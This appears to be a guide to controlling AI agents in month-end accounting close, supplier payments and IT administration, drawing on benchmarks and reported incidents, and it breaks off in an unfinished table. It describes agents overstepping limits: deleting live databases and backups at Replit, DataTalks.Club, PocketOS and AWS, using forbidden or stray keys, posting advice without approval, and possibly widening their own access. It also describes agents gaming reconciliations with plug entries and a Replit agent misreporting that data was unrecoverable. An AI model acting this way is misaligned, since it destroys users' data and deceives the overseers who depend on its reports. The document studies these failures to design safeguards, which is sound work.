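Accountants start the month-end close by posting the entries that are still missing, such as late supplier invoices and the month's share of annual costs. If the company paid $12,000 in January for a year of insurance, they record $1,000 of it as an expense each month. An agent can easily post that entry because it is the same every month, but the agent has to stop after December.

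Next, the accountants reconcile the cash account with the bank statement, and other totals with the sub-ledgers, which are the detailed lists behind them. The payables sub-ledger, for example, lists every unpaid supplier bill. If those bills add up to $61,300 and the ledger shows that the company owes suppliers $60,900, somebody has to find the cause of the $400 difference.

The accountant then records accruals, which are estimates of unbilled costs, such as $4,000 for June's electricity. When the $4,300 bill arrives in July, the accountant cancels the estimate and records the bill. If an agent records the bill without cancelling the estimate, the books show $8,300 in electricity costs for one month, even though every entry balances.

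The accountants also explain large differences from the budget or the previous month. If repair costs have tripled, somebody should know which machine broke. This step catches errors only if the explanation comes from outside the ledger. If an agent sees three repair entries and reports that costs rose because there were more repairs, it hasn't established that the repairs took place.

Finally, the head of accounting locks the period, so nobody can add or change entries for that month. The company can then send the figures to its bank or tax authority knowing that they won't change. If someone finds an error later, the accountant normally corrects it with an entry in the current month.

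### An entry with nothing behind it

Suppose the ledger shows $84,200 in the bank on June 30, but the bank statement shows $81,700. An agent has to explain the $2,500 difference. It finds a $900 customer payment that the company recorded on June 30 and the bank received on July 1, which is a normal timing difference. The other $1,600 is a payment to a repair company that appears twice on the bank statement but only once in the ledger.

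In fact, the company paid the same bill twice by mistake. The agent assumes that there was a second repair and posts an entry for it:

| | The agent's entry | The correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| Debit | Repairs, $1,600 | Owed to us by the repair company, $1,600 |
| Credit | Cash, $1,600 | Cash, $1,600 |
| Cash in the ledger afterwards | $82,600 | $82,600 |
| Minus the customer's $900, not yet at the bank | $81,700 | $81,700 |
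| Agrees with the bank statement? | Yes | Yes |
| June profit | $1,600 too low | Correct |

Each entry balances and makes the ledger match the bank's records, so rerunning the reconciliation won't reveal the mistake. The agent has recorded a repair that never happened, and nobody will ask for the $1,600 back.

A plug is an accounting entry made only to close a gap. People post plugs, especially close to a deadline, but an agent could post dozens in a night, each with a plausible description. The accounts would then look tidier than if an honest clerk had left the differences open.

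A company can make plugs less likely by telling the agent that a list of unexplained differences is an acceptable result. It should also prevent the agent from posting to any account it reconciles, so that someone else has to approve the entry. The ERP system can flag any proposed entry that exactly equals an open difference. The accountant who reviews the entry should ask for the repair company's second invoice, which doesn't exist in this case.

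### Paying suppliers

Before paying a bill, accounts payable staff do the three-way match, choose the expense account and check that the company hasn't already paid it. Duplicates that differ slightly are hard for simple software to catch. A supplier might email invoice 1047 and later send a paper copy, which a clerk enters as INV-1047. Software that looks for identical numbers treats these as two bills, but an agent would probably recognize them as one. The agent could also reject a genuine bill as a duplicate, such as one from a cleaning company that charges $850 every month.

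An agent can then prepare a payment batch, which lists the bills that are due and the account that will receive each payment. A person should release it, as with payroll. At a company with thousands of small bills, the approver can examine every payment above a set amount and a random sample of the rest, then release the whole batch. The approval screen should show whether a supplier's account number has changed since the last payment, because a false invoice may list a new account.

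A company shouldn't rely on an agent's instructions to enforce its purchasing rules. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tested agents on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system. The agents had to fill customers' orders on time and at the lowest cost while following rules on suppliers, stock and invoicing. They followed all the rules in only 25.9% of trials. On harder tasks, they broke explicit rules as well as choosing more expensive suppliers.

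A company that buys only from approved suppliers should still set up its ERP system to block orders to anyone else, even though planning production is harder than paying a bill and newer models have replaced the ones in this test.

### How errors build up over a year

In 2025, Penrose Labs tested whether language models could close the books of a real software company month after month. The test, AccountingBench, used a year of the company's financial data and compared the models' accounts with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes Penrose as a team of AI researchers in New York. In its summary of the study, the accounting firm GMA CPA warns that small errors in this work can compound.

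In the test, the best models' accounts were close to the accountant's in the early months but drifted away later in the year. A one-month test would not have shown this.

Errors build up partly because each month starts with the previous month's closing balances. An agent may also copy its own mistakes. If it records a $500 monthly software subscription as equipment in January and follows that entry in later months, the ledger will show $6,000 of equipment that doesn't exist by December, before depreciation. An accountant who corrects the entry during the January close can prevent the other 11 errors.

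The models in that test are well out of date, so the study is now useful mainly as a reason to test an agent over several consecutive closes.

### How reliably agents complete close tasks

The most detailed recent test is APEX-Accounting, built by Mercor, which sells training data and tests for AI, and Ramp, a finance software company. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks at ten fictional companies, each in the middle of a month-end close. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped create the test. The tasks cover reconciliation, data entry, explaining differences, and accruals and similar schedules.

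The agent gets a short request, like one a manager might send, and has to find the relevant files itself. An AI grader then checks its answer against a list of criteria, about 14 on average, such as whether it found a specific error or gave the right total. The grader agreed with human experts on 97% of criteria.

Nine models attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Its results ranged from 51.0% on accruals and schedules to 59.4% on reconciliation.

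An average like this can hide how often an agent finishes a whole task correctly, so the researchers also report two stricter measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent gets fully right in at least one of k attempts. Pass^k is the share that it gets fully right in every one of k attempts. Two imaginary agents show why the difference matters:

| | Always right on half the tasks, always wrong on the rest | Right half the time on every task |
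|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

If the inconsistent agent's attempts are independent, its Pass^8 is 0.5^8 and its Pass@8 is 1 − 0.5^8. A company could give the consistent agent the half of the work it does well, but would have to check everything the inconsistent agent did.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure when someone can easily pick the correct answer from several drafts. A programmer can often do this by running each program. An accountant with eight versions of an accrual may have to recalculate it to know which is right, so Pass^k is more relevant to the close.

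In July 2026, no model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks, or about four, in all eight attempts (Pass^8). Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8), at 21.5%, but it also failed at least once on almost nine in ten of those tasks. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. They found that none failed because the model couldn't use its tools, and about seven in ten failed because of faulty reasoning. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The researchers also note that a model may find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of its final entry.

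A sample task shows how matching totals can mislead an agent. A law firm asked for a review of its client cost advances, the costs it pays for clients and expects to recover. Both the ledger and the supporting schedule showed a balance of zero, and Muse Spark concluded from the match that nothing needed correcting. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of recoverable attorney fees as its own expense, so the amount was missing from both balances. The model found the bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the money.

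Newer models do better. In late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Gemini 4 Argon with the top score of 71.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. The comparison with July is rough because Mercor has since cut the test to 100 tasks and changed how it averages attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that the best models "fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try", and their Pass^8 can't be higher than that share.

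Consistency has probably improved as well, so 2.6% may be too low for today's best models. In September, Mercor (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got 56.3% of tasks right in all four attempts on a separate test of professional work. That test covers banking, law and consulting, so it doesn't measure consistency in accounting. Even at 56.3%, the agent would fail at least one of four attempts on more than 40% of tasks.

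### Fixed rules against agents at finding errors

Much of the checking in a month-end close doesn't require an agent. Ordinary software can list every duplicate invoice number or every entry dated outside the month, and it gives the same answer each time. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) compared fixed rules with agents on malha, a test of finding errors in finished accounts, so the results don't show how well agents post entries.

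The researchers generated a year of records for fictional Brazilian companies, including tax filings and scanned documents, and planted errors in them. They priced each missed error using the fines in Brazilian law, in some cases adjusted for the chance of an audit. Each false alarm cost R$250 (250 Brazilian reais) for the time someone would spend investigating it. These were the average losses for 60 companies with poor-quality scans:

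| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Report no errors | R$26,430 |
| Agent that can view the scans | R$7,458 |
| Strong set of fixed rules | R$4,514 |
| The same rules plus an agent | R$3,835 |
| The same rules, with a model used only to transcribe the scans | R$682 |

The fixed rules beat the agent alone. Adding an agent to the rules lowered the average loss slightly, but it raised the loss at 45 of the 60 companies. The agent found nine more real errors and raised 123 more false alarms. If each false alarm cost more than about R$581, using the rules alone would be better.

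The best method used the model to transcribe each page and left the rest to the rules. Its average loss matched that of the rules on clean scans. The rules had done worse on poor scans because the older text-recognition software misread them, and better transcription fixed that. This arrangement also limits the model's mistakes to transcription errors, which a clerk can check against the page.

Rules fail when something changes that nobody planned for. When the researchers wrote the month on delivery stamps as a word instead of a number, the rules missed all 15 late deliveries and the agent found every one. When they reworded three other kinds of error, the agent found only 20 of 45. A new rule could catch all of these, but somebody first has to notice that the old one has stopped working.

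The researchers call these results exploratory. Before the test, they had decided that a checking program must confirm every planted error, and it confirmed only 121 of 123. The agents used one small, inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better. The rules had an advantage because the researchers added some of them after choosing the error types, whereas a real company doesn't know in advance which errors it will have. The results still support running fixed checks first and giving an agent the cases those checks can't settle.

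### Whether agents can correct their own work

Software that detects when an agent's figures don't add up could prompt the agent to try again. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, which had to produce journal entries and a balance sheet from bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. The best model produced a fully correct balance sheet for 46% of the ordinary bundles.

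Several models were better at writing entries than balance sheets. The researchers therefore had software add up a model's entries and report any difference from its balance sheet. It might report that the model gave current assets as $48,500 when its entries added up to $51,300. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models they tested.

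The feedback had a serious drawback. Some bundles contained documents that contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. After feedback, the models identified fewer of these contradictions, with drops of 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the Gemini drop could be due to chance. The researchers explain that the feedback pushed models to reconcile the figures when they should have questioned the documents.

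The same thing could happen in the bank reconciliation with the double payment. If the software reports only that $1,600 is unexplained, the agent may look for an entry of that amount. A company that uses this kind of feedback should have separate software or a person check for contradictions first and let the agent correct only its arithmetic.

Requiring a supporting document for each entry is a limited safeguard because an agent can cite the wrong one. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52% of the cases where it chose the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced that rate by 1.4 percentage points, while giving the model only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4. A company can do something similar by giving the agent the documents for one transaction at a time. Software can then compare the supplier, date and amount on the cited invoice with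 the entry.

None of this helps if the agent has misunderstood the task. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, tested more than 20 agents on MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks that each require building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The top agent passed 16% of them. Passing requires good layout and documentation as well as correct answers, but excluding the easy tasks, the top agent got the numbers right only 59% of the time.

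Misread instructions caused 44% of attempts with wrong numbers, and poor professional judgment caused another 28%. One agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month. Among the strongest agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of such attempts, while technical mistakes were much less common. The tasks involve financial models rather than ledger entries, but an accountant's request for an accrual is just as easy to misread.

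The agents' checks often missed such mistakes because they used the agents' own figures. One agent forecast a number by averaging the past five years' values, then confirmed that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those values, as any average does. An accountant who reviews an agent's accrual should therefore read the original request and the contract before looking at the agent's checks.

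### Are the tests harder than ordinary bookkeeping?

An ordinary month's bookkeeping is probably easier than the APEX-Accounting tasks. Benchek and colleagues chose these tasks partly because three leading models had scored badly on them. They also excluded tasks in which the agent would need to ask a question, although an accountant who is unsure can ask a colleague. An agent also fails a whole task if it misses one criterion. With an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria, it would meet all of them only about half the time.

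Results on simpler tasks support this objection. In the FinBalance study, Gemini 3 Flash's entries produced the right balance sheet every time at the easiest level and 46% of the time at the hardest. DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 bookkeeping tasks, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. That is better than the APEX scores in July but still far too low for unattended posting. DualEntry sells AI accounting software, so it has a commercial reason to show that general-purpose models need its software around them.

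Real companies' files can be harder in other ways. The test companies in APEX-Accounting have all the documents needed for one defensible answer, and FinBalance provides clean text. *FINCH* (2025) used real spreadsheets and emails, many from the former energy company Enron, with confusing layouts and faulty formulas. The best system, GPT 5.1 Pro, completed 38.4% of the 172 jobs, including 44.3% of those with one or two tasks and 23.5% of longer ones. That system is about a year old, but a typical finance department's files are still about as messy as they were then.

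Accuracy still matters when an agent works inside the ledger. The agent can mistake a double payment for a second repair, and it can post the entry sooner than an agent that has to move data between systems. Some vendors think accuracy is the wrong thing to worry about, including Digits, which argues that "accuracy was never the bottleneck" and that the real trouble comes from moving data out of the accounting system and back. Digits is right that each transfer can leave two systems with different figures.

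The strongest evidence for AI in bookkeeping comes from accountants who use it as an assistant. Murray (2025) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, which found that accountants who use generative AI close the books faster and can support more clients. This supports letting agents prepare the work, but it doesn't show what would happen if the accountants stopped checking it.

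The objection is therefore a good reason to separate routine entries from difficult ones. Suppose an agent handles 200 routine entries a month with a 1% error rate and ten difficult ones with a 50% error rate. On average, it makes two errors in the routine entries and five in the difficult ones. An accountant who reviews only the difficult entries checks less than 5% of the total but sees about 70% of the errors. The accountant should decide in advance which types of entry are difficult, because an agent that misreads a contract may not flag it as difficult.

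### Ledger and payables actions by level of authority

Recurring entries and manual entries need different controls, even though they look alike in the ledger. A recurring entry follows a schedule that an accountant has already approved, so a reviewer can check the entry against it in seconds. A manual entry depends on someone's judgment about an unusual event. Estimates also need an accountant, who may know that a factory was closed for half the month or that a supplier is about to send a large bill.

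| Level | Ledger or payables action | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Matching bank payments with ledger entries when the amount, date and reference agree | A match changes no balance, and staff can undo it before the period closes |
| Acts alone | Listing differences that it can't explain | The agent can't post an entry to remove them |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Matching supplier invoices with orders and delivery records | Warehouse staff create the delivery records, and a clerk checks all mismatches and a sample of matches before payment |
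| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Posting recurring entries, such as monthly insurance | An accountant compares them with the approved schedule before locking the period |
| Proposes for approval | Manual entries | An accountant opens the source document and confirms that the event happened |
| Proposes for approval | Estimates of unbilled costs | An accountant checks the contract and asks the department concerned; software confirms that last month's estimate has been canceled |
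| Proposes for approval | Adding a new supplier | The record stays blocked until a second person confirms the bank account by phone, using a number that isn't from the invoice |
| Proposes for approval | Preparing a payment batch | The approver sees any changed account numbers and possible duplicates |
| May not act | Releasing payments | The company may be unable to get the money back |
| May not act | Posting an entry to clear a difference that nobody has explained | The entry would hide the error that the reconciliation found |
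| May not act | Locking a period or reopening a closed one | Lenders or the tax authority may already have the figures, so the head of accounting should decide and record the reason |

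## IT settings and access rights

Agents have done their best-documented damage in IT, mostly by deleting live data. One wrong setting there can also weaken the controls on payroll, personnel and accounting at the same time.

### How companies normally change a system

Most IT departments follow a similar sequence for any sizable change. Suppose a company wants everyone to use a second login step. An engineer writes a request that explains what will change, whom it affects and how to reverse it, then tries the change on a test copy of the system. A colleague approves it, and the engineer schedules it for Saturday night, well away from the pay run. Before starting, the engineer saves the old settings and sets a deadline, say 2 a.m., for restoring them if people still can't log in.

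An agent can draft a change request, run the tests and write the instructions for undoing the change. If a colleague approves ten commands and the fourth returns an error, that approval doesn't cover a different command that the agent tries instead. The company can have ordinary software run exactly the approved commands and stop at the first error, so that the agent has to submit a new request.

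Many IT settings can apply to one person or to everyone, and the screen may look almost the same in both cases. An agent that disconnects one employee from the office printer causes a call to the help desk, but an agent that misconfigures the server that checks passwords can lock out 5,000 people, possibly including the engineers who would fix it. Software can count the accounts a change would affect and hold the change for approval if there is more than one.

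Granting access needs separate rules even when it affects only one person, because it can increase what the agent itself can do. An agent that can add people to the payroll group could add its own account. If the company blocks that, the agent might still create a new account with payroll access, or reset a payroll manager's password and log in as the manager. It might do any of this just to get past an "access denied" message while repairing a payroll report.

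Mistakes that give people too much access are also hard to notice, because people seldom complain that they can open too many files. *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* (Braue, 2026) reports that companies are nevertheless letting agents create and change access rights. It cites a survey by the security company Delinea in which 90% of organizations were pressing IT staff to relax controls so that agents could work unimpeded.

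### Three deletions of live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still write to the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating each customer's test database from the live one, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

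*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code in February 2026 to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes servers and databases and keeps a list of everything it manages. That list was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started building everything again.

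Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old list to the new computer so the agent could compare it with the current one. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, decided that Terraform's "destroy" command would be cleaner than deleting items individually, and ran it. Because the old list described the live course platform, Terraform deleted the platform, two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups.

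Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised keeping the two sites' setups separate, but he refused, to save $5 to $10 a month. He was also watching when the agent proposed the destroy command, and let it continue because its reasoning sounded sensible.

The third deletion, in April 2026, hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token (a string of characters that works like a password for software) that it had found in an unrelated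 file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The live database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds.

PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data, but Railway later recovered it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the system deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

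Crane and Railway disagree about how the tokens and backups were designed. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular tasks. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also says the backups sat in the same volume as the data, while Railway says it kept separate disaster backups elsewhere.

Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its behavior. The record of the deletion command is much better evidence of what the agent did.

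These cases don't show how often agents delete data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security, and a rate can't be calculated without knowing how many agents were in use. Newer models still make this mistake. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026).

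### Blaming the agent or the person

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's Kiro agent change a live system in December. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The Decoder adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes.

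Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened in another part of Amazon.

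The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The permissions were too broad, but the agent may also have chosen to delete the environment, and Amazon didn't deny this in its statement. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same. But according to LeadDev, Amazon also called the agent's involvement "coincidental", which is convincing only if an engineer was about as likely to choose such a drastic fix. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whoever was at fault.

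An agent can also cause harm through advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question from a colleague. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer on the company's forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they had no right to see.

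Meta says that nobody mishandled user data, that the employee should have checked further, and that the agent made no technical changes itself. Removing the agent's write access to settings would therefore not have prevented the incident, but having a second person review the employee's change might have.

### Side effects an agent can't see

Business software often responds to one change by making others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. The test version had 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, none of which the agents could see.

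One workflow lowers a user's security clearance when the user has more than three devices, and another then removes any device that needs a higher clearance. When an agent assigns someone a fourth laptop, the system lowers that person's clearance and takes another laptop away, but the agent gets only a success message. In one example from the research, a single update produced 88 recorded changes in four database tables.

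The test has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent has to carry out a job of about 13 steps without breaking a stated rule, such as that nobody may have the same role as their manager. Another 50 ask it to identify which action broke a rule, and the other 134 ask it to predict either the effects of an action or the action behind a set of effects. For the first two kinds, the researchers compared agents that saw only the system's replies with agents that also saw a log of every change in the database. These are the results for the 50 jobs:

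| Model | Finished the job, replies only | Finished without breaking a rule, replies only | Finished the job, with log | Finished without breaking a rule, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Seeing the log helped every model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still broke a rule in almost half of the jobs it finished, and its cost per job rose from $1.79 to $3.60. Some jobs were impossible to do within the rules. The models had instructions to report these, but none of them identified one correctly.

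These rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, because experts designed the jobs as traps and the agents had to follow the steps in order. The models are also about a year old. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 729 tasks in ServiceNow and two other business systems, and the best agent completed about 80%. The tasks differ, so this result doesn't show whether newer models handle hidden side effects better.

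Their study does show why companies are tempted to give agents broad access. Agents limited to a fixed set of ready-made tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, while agents that could write their own commands completed 73% to 79%. One restricted agent was told to order an iPad but had no tool for placing orders, so it opened a support ticket. The test counted that as a failure, but in a real company somebody would have read the ticket and ordered the iPad. The agent at PocketOS, which could write its own commands, used one to delete the database.

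If an agent sees only the system's reply, a success message confirms little more than that the system accepted the command. A company can have separate software compare the records before and after the change, first on the test copy and then on the live system. It can also give the agent read-only access to the change log. Gupta and colleagues warn that such logs can be slow and expensive and often require extra access rights. Changes to roles and permissions are few and important, so the expense is probably worthwhile for them.

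### Backups, staged rollout and automatic rollback

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. At least one copy should be kept in a separate account that neither the agent's login nor any token it might find can open. The company can also set the storage to block all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days.

Somebody also has to check that the backups work. Grigorev now has software that builds a database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and keeps it on standby until the next night. This would reveal a missing or unreadable backup within a day, though the query wouldn't reveal every damaged record.

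Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion. That gives a company time to recover its main database, which people will miss within minutes. The delay won't help with a folder of old tax records that nobody opens until the next audit.

Even a good backup lacks any work done since it was made. If a company backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the company loses 21 hours of work. The restored records may also disagree with other systems. After PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

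A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty setting that affects many people. A company with 5,000 laptops might change 50 of them first, then 500, then the rest, and stop if problems appear. Picking a few laptops of every model, age and office for the first group would work better than picking at random. If a new setting breaks one laptop in 100, a random group of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one that breaks.

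Automatic rollback restores the old settings when something goes wrong. For example, software can monitor the share of failed logins and undo a change if that share doubles. A timer is safer for firewall rules, which control connections into and out of the company's network, because a wrong rule can lock out the engineer who would correct it. The timer restores the old rule after ten minutes unless the engineer can still connect and confirms the new one.

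Ordinary software should handle rollbacks, because an agent may keep trying new repairs. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can make a wrong decision worse "by taking additional actions based on that first mistake".

None of this helps much with access rights. If an agent gives 200 people access to the salary files, nothing stops working and no alarm goes off. Removing the access later doesn't undo what people have already read, so a person has to approve these changes in advance.

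### IT actions by level of authority

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself. Railway prefers to let agents act but make their actions reversible, for example by collecting proposed changes for a person to review and by delaying deletions. Railway sells hosting to people who use agents, so it has a commercial reason to favor this approach. The approach suits small changes that are easy to reverse, but Grigorev's rule is safer for deletions and access rights.

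When an employee leaves, an agent should disable their account without waiting for approval. The former employee might otherwise still log in, and staff can restore access in a minute if personnel gave the wrong date. Deleting the account's mailbox and files can wait for a person, because the company may need them for a dispute or an audit.

| Level | IT action | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
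| Acts alone | Resetting an ordinary employee's password | The login system confirms the employee's identity and the agent never sees the new password |
| Acts alone | Installing approved software on one computer | The agent can't add anything to the approved list, and staff can uninstall the software |
| Acts alone | Starting an extra backup | The new backup can't overwrite an older one |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Disabling a leaver's account | Personnel staff have confirmed the departure, and an IT clerk checks the account the next working day |
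| Proposes for approval | Installing or updating software on many computers | An engineer approves each stage of the rollout |
| Proposes for approval | Changing a firewall rule | A network engineer reads the exact rule, and a timer restores the old one unless the engineer confirms the change |
| Proposes for approval | Giving an employee the standard permissions for a job | The manager responsible for the system approves, and separate software makes the change so that the agent never needs the power to grant access |
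| Proposes for approval | Deleting duplicates or a leaver's files | An engineer checks the full list against the live system, and the deletion takes effect only after a delay |
| May not act | Deleting a live database or server | A restored backup may lack recent work, and other systems may no longer match it |
| May not act | Changing or deleting backups | The company may need them to recover from the agent's own mistake |
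| May not act | Changing logging settings | A gap in the log could hide what the agent did |
| May not act | Resetting the password of an administrator or a payroll employee | Whoever controls the new password gets that person's access |
| May not act | Creating new kinds of permission, or granting any to itself, another agent or an administrator | The agent could widen its own authority, directly or through another account |

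## Permissions, separated duties, hard limits and logs

Putting an action in the "may not act" category achieves little if the agent's login still allows it. Forbidding the action in the agent's prompt is a weak safeguard, because the agent may misread the instruction or ignore it when it gets in the way of the task. Improvado, a marketing data company, describes a night when its agents spent $1,768 using a key (a password for software) that they had been instructed in their prompt not to use. An agent had run into an obstacle, found the working key on its machine and carried on, and no alarm went off. Improvado has since replaced the instruction with controls on where it keeps its keys and how much its agents can spend.

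### Whose login the agent uses

Suppose an accounts clerk named Priya sets up an agent under her own login, and it changes 40 supplier records overnight. All 40 changes appear under her name in the audit trail, so if one record is wrong, nobody can tell from the trail whether she or the agent changed it. The agent also has all of her rights, including some it doesn't need, such as approving expense claims.

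| Login | What the audit trail shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's | The employee made the change | Nobody can separate the agent's work from the employee's |
| One shared by several programs | "SYSTEM" made the change | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or shut off only that one |
| The agent's own | The agent made the change | The trail doesn't show who asked for it |
| The agent's own, with the requester's name | The agent made the change for a named person | Every connected system has to keep both names |

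The last arrangement is the best. The agent should be able to do something only if both it and the requester have the right to do it. For scheduled tasks that nobody requests, the audit trail can record the employee responsible for the agent.

The United States has no finished standard for agent logins, so companies that deploy agents now have to choose their own methods. NIST, the federal standards agency, published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and used it to ask companies how they identify agents, control their access and prove afterwards which agent did what (NIST, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working methods.

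### Narrow permissions and tools that only draft

Least privilege means giving a login only the rights its task needs. An agent that prepares supplier invoices needs to read invoices, orders and delivery records and to create drafts, but it doesn't need to edit bank account numbers.

A permission should also limit where the agent can send data. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, describes a test in which Google's security company Mandiant persuaded an internal agent to copy confidential source code to the testers' account on the code-storage site GitHub. The agent could do this because the company using it had approved all of GitHub, not just the company's own account there.

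Before connecting an agent, a company should also correct old mistakes in its access rights. A salary file that everyone can open may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where it is, but an agent can find it in seconds. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) reported that language models were rapidly exposing such flaws by making internal data easy to search.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. If an accountant lets an agent edit a closed period during a difficult January close, the agent may still have that permission in June. Each extra permission should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.

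Credentials, such as passwords and keys, can expire too. If a key works for only 15 minutes, an agent that finds it in an old file can't use it. But an agent can make thousands of changes in 15 minutes, so expiry does little to limit the damage from a fast mistake. It is safer to keep the key in a separate program. The agent sends its request to that program, which adds the key only if the request is on an approved list. The agent never sees the key, so it can't use it for anything else. This would have stopped Improvado's agents, and probably the one that deleted PocketOS's database with a key it had found.

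A company can also limit the tools it provides. It might give an agent a tool that drafts a journal entry but none that posts one, so a clerk has to post it. A restricted agent will finish fewer tasks, as the ServiceNow tests showed. When it often gets stuck on the same task, the company can add one tool for that task rather than let the agent write unrestricted commands.

These limits have to be in the accounting system itself, not just on its screens. Many agents use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send instructions to another without opening a screen. Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026) warn in *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, an article from the accounting firm PwC, that many companies' approval steps and error checks work only on the screen. If the entry form asks for a second approver above $10,000, an agent that sends a $60,000 entry through the API may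 never trigger that approval request.

To know whether the system will hold a $60,000 entry from the agent, an engineer has to send one by the agent's route on a test copy of the system. Stone and colleagues recommend this kind of test over reading the settings, which show only what should happen.

### How several agents can break segregation of duties

A company might give each agent narrow rights and still let a group of agents do what no single employee may do. Suppose the company uses separate systems for purchasing and accounting, and lets an agent pay service invoices of up to $5,000 without a purchase order. A supplier, Hartwell Cleaning, changes its name to Hartwell Services. It then mistakenly resends, under its new name, a $4,800 invoice that the company paid last month.

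| System | Agent | What it may do | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
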